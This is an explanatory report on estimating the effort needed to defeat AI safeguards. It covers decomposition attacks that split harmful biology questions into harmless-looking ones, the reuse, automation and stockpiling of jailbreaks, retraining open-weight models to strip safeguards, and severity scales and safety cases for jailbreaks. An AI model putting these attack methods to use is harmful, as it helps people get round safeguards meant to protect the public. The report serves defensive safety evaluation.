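The layers also blocked harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of a harmless test set. Judging from tests of each safeguard alone, all seven together should have refused 60%, but they refused 83%, including many requests that no single safeguard had refused. Adding a layer can therefore block more harmless requests, and stop fewer attacks, than expected from testing that layer alone.

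We can learn little about strong layers from these results, because most of the seven hardly stopped anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that their method can't measure the correlation for a safeguard that blocks nearly everything, since it leaves too few failures to compare. Even the strong classifier's 3% held for only one kind of attack. A different kind got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

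Combining different kinds of safeguard may help more than adding more of the same kind. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) estimates that two AI judges checking an agent's actions are worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a fixed list of rules plus one judge is worth about 2. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

### Questions that look harmless

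An attacker may not need to get past these layers. Many harmful tasks can be split into questions that ordinary people also ask, and if a safeguard checks each question separately, there is no good reason for it to block any of them. Brown and colleagues cite the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

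The team tested splitting on 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, and the best of four jailbreaks raised this to 19%. Splitting the questions raised it to 45%, or 51% with an improved version, using at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question. A weak open-weight model working alone did little better than guessing.

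Splitting made the most difference for models that refused the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 82% with splitting, and 89% with the best jailbreak. A developer that makes jailbreaks harder may therefore push attackers towards splitting. The scores are only a rough measure of real help, because choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than completing a harmful project, and the team counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it.

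Splitting would be a fifth route in the invented tree. If an expert could write the questions and combine the answers in $3,000 worth of time, the route would cost $3,100 including accounts. It would need no jailbreak, and if the questions raised no alarms, the attacker would have no bans to avoid. For any task where it worked, it would be cheaper than bought access, and doubling the cost of jailbreaks would not change its cost.

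Brown and colleagues recommend monitoring all of a user's questions together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains where this stops working. A provider that can tell which requests belong to one task can block the task before the attacker has all the pieces. But an attacker may spread the requests over accounts that the provider can't connect. If ordinary users also arrive with new accounts and ask similar questions, the provider has to treat both groups alike, and any stricter rule will block more ordinary users.

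### Routes missing from the tree

The main objection to attack trees is that they leave out attacks nobody has thought of yet. A tree drawn before anyone had thought of splitting, for example, would have omitted it. Schneier accepts that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". In his 1999 article, he suggests giving the tree to someone else, letting them add whatever they can think of, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

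Published lists of threats can make the search more systematic. *MATRA* (2026) describes a procedure for building attack trees for AI agents. The analyst starts from a serious outcome, divides it into the attacker's objectives, and looks for techniques in catalogues from organisations such as NIST and MITRE. The analyst then works out where each technique could enter the particular system. This helps analysts avoid overlooking known attacks, but the catalogues don't include unpublished techniques.

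Omitting a route from an attack tree can make the estimated minimum cost too high but never too low, because adding a branch to an OR node can't raise the minimum. A low estimate is therefore easier to trust than a high one, as with tests of a single safeguard. Even if every known route costs at least $22,100, an omitted route might cost only a few hundred dollars.

Forgetting a necessary step, by contrast, makes a route look too cheap. The invented tree ends once the attacker has the model's help, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. If those cost $50,000 whichever model the attacker used, closing the $400 route would raise the project's total cost by only about 2%, from $50,400 to $51,500.

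## How the effort needed changes after release

Estimates in an attack tree, such as six hours or $400, need a date because they are correct only on the day they are made. Ciphers usually weaken over years, and their designers plan for it. A hosted AI model can lose most of its protection in the minute it takes someone to post a working prompt on a forum, and regain it when the provider blocks that prompt.

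### Sharing, reusing and automating jailbreaks

If finding a jailbreak costs C and it is used N times, the cost per use is C/N, as with the computation behind Logjam. If an expert spends 40 hours on the search at $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $8,000, which is $80 per use for 100 uses and 80 cents per use for 10,000.

On a hosted model, N is limited because each use of a jailbreak gives the provider another chance to notice it. If each use has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a patch, the jailbreak lasts for 1,000 uses on average, at $8 each. A finder who keeps it secret gets all of those uses, but if the finder posts it on a forum with 10,000 readers, most of them will be too late to use it before it is patched. The limit exists only if the provider acts on what it notices. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, broke a leading model in ten minutes with an attack that was already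 public but still worked.

Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak on other models or, as in McKenzie and colleagues' test, on other sets of safeguards. Suppose an attacker has ten old jailbreaks, each of which costs $2 to test and has a 15% chance of working on a new model. If the chances are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one works, which cuts the expected cost of a break from $8,000 to about $1,600. If all ten exploit the same weakness, they work or fail together, and the expected cost falls only to about $6,800.

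Automation makes the search for a jailbreak cheaper. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that defeated classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of human attack. The attack cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had spent about 3,700 hours to find one clearly universal jailbreak, time worth about $185,000 at an assumed $50 an hour.

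The first break cost far more than $330, because the institute had spent months developing the method. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. If development took one person six months at $15,000 a month, it cost $90,000. Spread over 100 breaks, that is $900 each, plus a few hundred dollars to run the attack. Dividing by N therefore works for methods as well as prompts, and a method can produce a new jailbreak after the provider has patched the old one.

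AI agents can also do some of the development, as they did for the Chrome exploit chain in August 2026. If they do the same for jailbreak research, the months of development that make up nearly all the effort behind a method like the institute's will shrink too.

### Patches, retrained classifiers and bans

A patch makes misuse more expensive even if the next jailbreak is no harder to find than the last, because the attacker has to find it sooner. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h, meaning that half of all jailbreaks stop working within that time. If the risk of a patch is constant, the average jailbreak lasts h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. An attacker who wants continuous access and pays $8,000 for each replacement would spend roughly these amounts:

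| Half-life of a jailbreak | Cost of continuous access per month |
|---|---|
| One year | $460 |
| One month | $5,500 |
| One week | $24,000 |
| One day | $170,000 |

With a half-life of one day, a jailbreak would work for about 35 hours on average, less than the 40 hours of work needed to find the next one. Fast patching can therefore stop a long criminal campaign. Someone who wants a single afternoon of help pays $8,000 in every row of the table, so fast patching does little against them.

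Retraining a classifier can raise the $8,000 as well, if the new version also blocks jailbreaks similar to the one it was trained on. But Davies expects attacks to become more complex in areas where dedicated adversaries keep trying. A developer that re-tests a classifier only with last year's attacks will therefore overestimate how much effort it takes to break the new version. Some updates also make a model easier to break, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found when they compared successive training stages of Tulu 3.

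Bans force attackers to buy new accounts, which matters most for automated attacks. The institute's attack on the GPT-5 classifier took about 800,000 queries, from accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. If OpenAI had closed each account after 100 queries and each new one had cost $5, the accounts would have cost $40,000, nearly 200 times the $210 the institute spent. The institute expects that repeated flags on an ordinary account would lead to a ban, and it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

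How much all this adds to an attacker's effort depends on how fast providers respond. The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about its method before publishing, and both had developed measures against it by the time the post appeared. The post does not report how many days either company took. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but that is a design target, not a measurement.

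A provider could measure the lifetimes of jailbreaks by testing old ones against its current system every day. Suppose it follows 20 of them for 30 days. Fifteen stop working, after six days on average, and five still work at the end, so their lifetimes are right-censored. The 20 jailbreaks worked for a total of 15 × 6 + 5 × 30 = 240 days, during which 15 failed, so the estimated average lifetime is 240/15 = 16 days and the half-life is about 11 days. A provider that left out the five still working would report an average of six days and greatly overestimate how fast it patches jailbreaks.

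### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

The half-life also affects when an attacker should use a jailbreak. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that skilled attackers may save their best ones for more capable models. Using a jailbreak today could lead the provider to discover and patch it, and the same jailbreak may be more useful next year, when models can do more harmful work. If so, the attacks seen in public make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

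The post expresses this as a small model. The chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value rises by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. An attacker who waits Δ months can then expect

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

where using the jailbreak at once is worth 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, h/ln 2 − τ, or no wait at all if that is negative. For τ the post takes 4.3 months, from the evaluation organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. The formula then gives these results:

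| Half-life | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

Governments and criminals already stockpile software exploits for similar reasons. The last row uses a half-life of five years. According to the post, that is Ablon and Bogart's estimate of the median time before someone else discovers and discloses a secret software flaw. With that half-life, an attacker gains a lot by waiting.

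But the post's conclusion depends on the half-life of a jailbreak, which it assumes rather than measures. If the half-life is less than about three months, the same formula implies that the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. Jailbreaks probably stop working sooner than software exploits, because a software company has to get its customers to install a fix, while an AI provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once. A saved jailbreak also has to work on a future model, behind classifiers that the provider will have retrained in the meantime. The post acknowledges that some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, so the half-life probably varies a lot between companies.

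The formula also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. The post mentions the possibility that a careful attacker could instead use it now on a few valuable tasks at little risk. The value of waiting also may not rise in a straight line, since it could level off in some areas of misuse and accelerate in others.

The post makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on the half-life. Many people with the skills to develop strong jailbreaks, such as professional hackers, may not have tried because today's models are too weak to be useful to them. They would start once the models improved. The typical effort needed to break an unchanged safeguard would then fall, because the new attackers would be more skilled than those who had tested it in public.

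When people hoard the attacks they discover, a quiet forum or an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence that a safeguard is strong. Hoarding affects tests by hired experts much less, because the experts are paid to use whatever they find.

A patient attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if an open-weight model will soon be able to do the same work. In October, the best open models trailed the closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review reporting.

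### Retraining an open-weight model

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. The effort needed to break a given release can therefore only fall, as attackers find better methods and computing gets cheaper.

Modified versions of an open-weight model can be shared without any natural limit, because no provider is monitoring their use. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3. By the end of that month the Palo Alto startup Abliteration had launched a version without many of the usual safeguards, as Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. People who use this version don't have to retrain anything themselves.

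When an attacker retrains a model to remove a safeguard, researchers measure the effort in training steps, data and computing. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a small batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Tamirisa and colleagues designed one of those safeguards, TAR, to survive retraining, but two other teams found that it did so poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

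Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful material. The safeguard quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. An attacker could therefore remove it without dangerous data, and a company adapting the model for its own business might remove it by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, so that models would not learn it in the first place, rather than suppressing the knowledge after training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A filter that combined a keyword search with a small classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. The team then attacked the filtered models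 by retraining them on scientific text about biological threats. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Ten thousand steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $70 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The team stopped there, so the result doesn't show how much more retraining the models would have withstood. The team also measured success indirectly, using test questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. They left some questions out because a model could guess the answers. On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%.

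Attackers may not need to retrain a filtered model if they have the right documents. The filtered models answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers note that a model adds little in that situation, since a person who can find the passage can also read it. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

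### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had almost no protection against use in hacking. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that its safeguards didn't block work on exploits or other offensive hacking. An attacker was therefore limited only by what the model could do.

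For the next version, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data, testing whether each could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Within three attempts per task, the full-data version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.

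If every task takes an attacker the same effort to try, the removal raised the average effort needed for a working exploit by about 12%. The rest of the training had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, so an attacker using it had to try three tasks on average for each success. With K3.1 Pro, an attacker has to try about 1.2. Moonshot's best open model therefore became much more useful to attackers between July and October, despite the filtering.

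Maier says that nobody set out to train the model to hack, and that much of its hacking ability came from broad coding data. This may be why filtering the training data worked less well for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a useful coding assistant, but finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as fixing them.

### The cost of teaching it again

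An attacker never has to spend more than it would cost to teach the model the missing material, however thorough the filter. We can roughly estimate that ceiling for O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their stronger filter removed about 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training, which used 500 billion tokens, and 9.4% from a final stage of 50 billion. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens. At the speed of the 17-hour attack, retraining on all of them would take about 5,200 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000.

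The real cost would probably be lower, because the filter removed any document with two or more words from a list, and most of that text is likely harmless. An attacker who could pick out the relevant part would need much less computing. But the estimate leaves out the work of collecting the text and the skill needed to run the training. A model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would also cost far more to retrain than one with 6.9 billion. Moonshot's test measured how much ability the filtering removed, but not how much retraining it would take to restore it.

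Attackers can skip the retraining if another developer has released a model that still has the knowledge. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, more than the filtered Kimi.

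## Scoring attacks by time, expertise and reach

Hours, dollars and training steps each measure one part of attacker effort. An attack may also need confidential design documents or a rare machine, which are hard to price. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, handles this by giving points for each thing an attacker needs. The total is called the attack potential.

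### Five factors and a total

These are the points in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual that evaluators follow:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
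| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Restricted knowledge is information a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is information only a few people have. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack requires. Bespoke equipment is specially made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

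An attack that scores 0 to 9 points requires Basic attack potential. The higher grades are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). To be certified as resistant to attackers with High potential, a product must have no known working attack below 25 points. In the manual's example, a product fails because of a single attack worth 21 points. The rating therefore depends on the lowest-scoring attack the evaluators know of. If an attacker could save time by buying better equipment, the evaluators use whichever combination of time and equipment scores fewer points.

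The manual also includes a worked example of an attack on a terminal protected by a numeric passcode of at least four digits. The terminal's rules leave 5,026 possible four-digit passcodes and allow 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average to guess one. A layman could do this with standard equipment and no knowledge of the product, and the attack scores one point.

Common Criteria doesn't score motivation, explaining that a strong motive may lead attackers to acquire more skill and equipment, but that it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from it. Evaluators can rule out an attack that takes longer than the window of opportunity, such as two weeks' work on a key that changes every week. But if attackers can also reach the machine over a network, evaluators can't rule out a two-week attack just because guards would notice someone standing at the machine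 for that long. Attackers reach hosted AI models over a network, so a provider would need evidence that its bans and updates interrupt them.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score for the whole attack. Smart card evaluators instead give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, then add the two. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The rules assume that a second attacker repeats the attack on another card by following the first attacker's written instructions.

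Suppose an expert takes two weeks to find a jailbreak, after which a layman can reuse it in minutes. The expert uses public information, an ordinary computer and a few accounts that the provider doesn't monitor. If we count accounts as copies of the product, the scores are:

| Factor | General method | Smart cards: finding | Smart cards: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 0 |
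| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 2 |

The general method rates the jailbreak as Basic. If the provider monitored accounts closely enough to make access moderately difficult, the score would rise to 12, or Enhanced-Basic. The jailbreak scores 11 on the smart-card scale, where a card earns no rating unless the easiest attack on it scores at least 16.

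If every reuse instead took an expert another two weeks, the smart-card total would rise from 11 to 21, enough for an Enhanced-Basic rating. The general score would rise only from 8 to 10, because it counts expertise once and adds the extra two weeks to the elapsed time. The smart-card method therefore distinguishes much better between a jailbreak that anyone can copy and one that needs an expert every time.

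It also has a rule for techniques that become common knowledge. Evaluators count the work of inventing a new type of attack only until a date set by the certification body, the organisation that issues the certificate. After that date, the invented jailbreak's score would fall from 11 to 3 if using its technique on a new model took no further expert work. When an attacker extracts a master key shared by all the cards, repeating the attack adds no points, because the instructions already contain the key. A universal jailbreak posted on a forum is similar.

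ENISA acknowledges that some attackers, such as rival criminal groups, may not share their instructions. But one shared attack can do enormous damage. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, says in slides comparing the two methods that for connected devices "scaling of attacks is catastrophic". It adds that these devices often receive regular patches, while smart cards are often difficult or impossible to update. Hosted AI models resemble connected devices in both respects.

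### Why points are not costs

Common Criteria says its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The most serious problem with treating them as costs is that the score adds points for time and expertise, while a wage bill multiplies hours by a rate that depends on expertise. An attack that needs an expert scores six points more than one a layman could carry out, whether it takes a day or six months. At assumed wages of $200 and $20 an hour, hiring the expert instead of the layman would add $1,440 to the cost of a day's work and about $173,000 to the cost of six months' work.

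Attacks with the same score can differ greatly in cost. A proficient person working for three months with standard equipment scores 13 points, and so does an expert working for a day with a bespoke machine. At $50 an hour, the first attack costs about $24,000. If the machine costs $1 million, the second costs about 40 times as much.

The time bands also suit chips better than jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another, but both times score zero because they are under a day. A single expert with public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment would have to work for more than six months to reach Beyond High. None of the successful jailbreaks in the company tests took anywhere near that long. A version for AI safeguards would need finer bands for minutes and hours.

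High scores for time are often estimates. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months and says evaluators are unlikely to spend longer than three months attacking a product. Evaluators can award points for a longer attack only if measurements from shorter tests support the extrapolation. For a chip, they may be able to measure how many more readings an attack needs to recover a key, but there is no such formula for how long a search for a jailbreak will take.

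### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Points for time and skill don't measure what an attacker gains, which was the main issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

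Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, triggered the government's response. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

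Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. White House AI adviser David Sacks said the company had prioritized keeping its consumer model available over safety, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same work. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as a precaution. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,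 and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5.

By 18 June, Anthropic and the White House had begun work on a common way to judge jailbreaks. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, says the benchmarks were to include how far an attacker had bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities this exposed and its real-world consequences. These benchmarks describe how severe a jailbreak is, but not the effort needed to find it, which can be weeks for a trivial bypass and an afternoon for a dangerous one.

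### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale combines severity with some parts of attacker effort. It has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
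| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic may raise the calculated level, for instance when several jailbreaks are more dangerous together, but can't lower it.

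The last two axes resemble the smart-card distinction between finding an attack and repeating it, but here less effort means a higher score. Ease of weaponization measures how little work and skill with language models an attacker needs to use a jailbreak they already have. Discoverability measures how easy the jailbreak is to obtain. The hypothetical two-week jailbreak would score high for ease of weaponization from the start. Its discoverability score would rise to the maximum once somebody posted it, even though neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

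Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, and no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been large. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same result would score zero for capability gain and the jailbreak would be CJS-0.

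This is a sensible way to estimate uplift, but it makes the scale a poor measure of safeguard strength. If a competitor released a capable model with no safeguards, the severity scores of jailbreaks against a developer's model could fall even though the developer's own safeguards hadn't changed. The score also depends on the example chosen. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell might also find flaws that no scanner knows about, and graders would miss this if they scored only the flaw in the report.

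Anthropic's tests of other models suggest that the Amazon bypass gave attackers little or no capability gain. On the draft scale, the bypass would score CJS-0 if the gain were zero, even though it led to the withdrawal of two models. An official who doubted those tests, or thought the same technique would work on harder targets, could reasonably have given it a higher score. Under the scale, the experiment that could settle this disagreement is giving the same task to other available models.

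Adding the scores causes the same problem as it does in the Common Criteria. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret, hard-to-use jailbreak that greatly helps experts with many types of attack might score 4, 4, 0 and 0. A public, easy-to-use jailbreak that helps a little with a few types might score 1, 1, 3 and 3. Both total 8, but a well-funded group would much prefer the first. Adding the scores would be justified if one point multiplied the expected harm by the same amount on every axis, which researchers would have to check against real incidents.

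### Other scales and the record of CVSS

0DIN, which pays bounties for flaws in AI models, had already published a score of its own. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates it on a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM measure how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, RT measures how well it adapts to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous its output is. The weights add up to 1, and each variable runs from 0 to 1. None of the variables measures how long the jailbreak took to find.

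The weights can decide which of two jailbreaks scores as worse. Suppose one works on every vendor's models and every subject, but its answers score only 0.4 for danger. Another scores 0.2 for vendors, 0.1 for models and the maximum for subjects and danger. With 0DIN's weights, the first scores 8.2 and the second about 6.7. If we gave danger a weight of 0.6, subjects 0.2, and vendors and models 0.1 each, the first would score 6.4 and the second 8.3. 0DIN's weights suit someone who wants to know how many companies need to issue a fix, while the alternative weights suit someone worried about a single weapon project.

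0DIN tests the output against fixed tasks. At first these covered an illegal drug, a nerve agent, a copyrighted novel and a censored historical event. 0DIN later expanded the set to seven tasks because people who submitted jailbreaks kept applying the same techniques to new subjects.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

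Both Anthropic and the Forum took the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a model. Security teams have used it for nearly two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CVSS as a valuable common language but a poor guide to what to fix first. It cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. US federal agencies used to set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, but the government has replaced that rule with a decision method that also considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

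The same could happen with jailbreak scores, because the harm depends on what the model can do where it is installed. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's production systems. The same jailbreak is far more serious against the agent, but the four CJS axes don't include the model's permissions. OWASP, a software-security organisation, is developing a broader scoring system for AI that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber's main fear is that every company and regulator will adopt a different scale and leave users to translate between them.

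### Who gives the score

Developers have the same incentive to understate severity when they score jailbreaks of their own models as when they grade bounty submissions. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level helps only after someone has scored the four axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies listen but dispute the severity of its findings. They add that companies may fear putting a serious flaw in writing, because someone harmed by the model could later use the record in court.

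Smart-card makers have less control over their scores. A separate laboratory calculates the score and explains its reasons, which the manufacturer can challenge. If the two can't agree, ENISA's rules give the certification body the final decision. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and those decisions would appear in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other companies to join the work and extend it beyond cyber misuse.

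### A rough scale or none

Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a common way to describe roughly how serious they are is still useful. The events of June support this. The government and the company had no agreed standard for when a bypass justified withdrawing a model, and users lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. A shared scale might not have prevented the withdrawal, but with one, officials could have asked for the comparison with weaker models on the first day.

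Shared examples can make scoring on a rough scale more consistent. Under the Common Criteria, chipmakers, laboratories and certification bodies maintain a shared catalogue of attacks, and certification bodies can supply examples to guide scoring. AI companies could build a similar collection from jailbreaks they have fixed. If several outside graders scored each jailbreak independently, the spread of their scores would show how much a one-level difference means. Publishing the hours, skills, accounts and tools behind each score would also let anyone who disagreed with the weights recalculate the score.

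## From attacker effort to risk

A developer that has measured attacker effort in hours, dollars or points still has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough for it to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asks which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they can set for a given level of risk. The answer depends on the attackers, because forty hours of work would deter someone with an afternoon to spare but not someone who plans to spend a year making a weapon.

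Clymer and colleagues propose a method in the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer has a model that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, such as deaths per year, and has to show that releasing the model with its safeguards won't add more than this limit.

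### Evasion curves

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered to cause the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

Each tester's results form an evasion curve, which shows how many requests the tester has fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards. The curve is more informative than the time to a first break because it also shows how long later answers take. Two testers might both need 30 hours for the first answer, after which one needs ten minutes for each further answer and the other needs three hours. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them.

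Clymer and colleagues want any errors to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The testers should be more skilled than novices and may choose the easiest requests first. They may also use anything a novice could find or buy, including black-market jailbreaks. Contractors earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer.

Testers measure the time penalty for bans separately, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't try. The developer then adds the adjusted penalty to the curves as well.

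The daily patches need another adjustment, because a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time. In the test, the developer therefore patches a jailbreak after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If real attackers could use answers faster than that, the test would overstate the safeguards' strength.

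### The uplift model

The next step is to convert the extra time into expected harm. Uplift here means the harm expected with the guarded model available, minus the harm expected if the developer had released no model:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

- a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage if one succeeds.
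- f(t) describes the attackers' willingness to spend time, as the share of attempts that last for a time t.
- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the guarded model.

A fourth equation connects p_post to the evasion curves:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with an unguarded model, Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per month, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. At 30 requests a month, 90 requests take three months. If evading the safeguards for them takes another two months, the attacker needs five months to reach the same chance of success as after three months with an unguarded model.

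The paper's equation for R(none) uses p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a misprint, because p_none fits the definitions and p_pre would count an unguarded model's help as part of the risk without AI.

Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' willingness to spend time and the chance of success without AI. They base p_pre and Q on tests of what the model can do without safeguards.

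### A worked example

Suppose 100 people a year attempt the same kind of attack. These figures are invented:

| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success with an unguarded model | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
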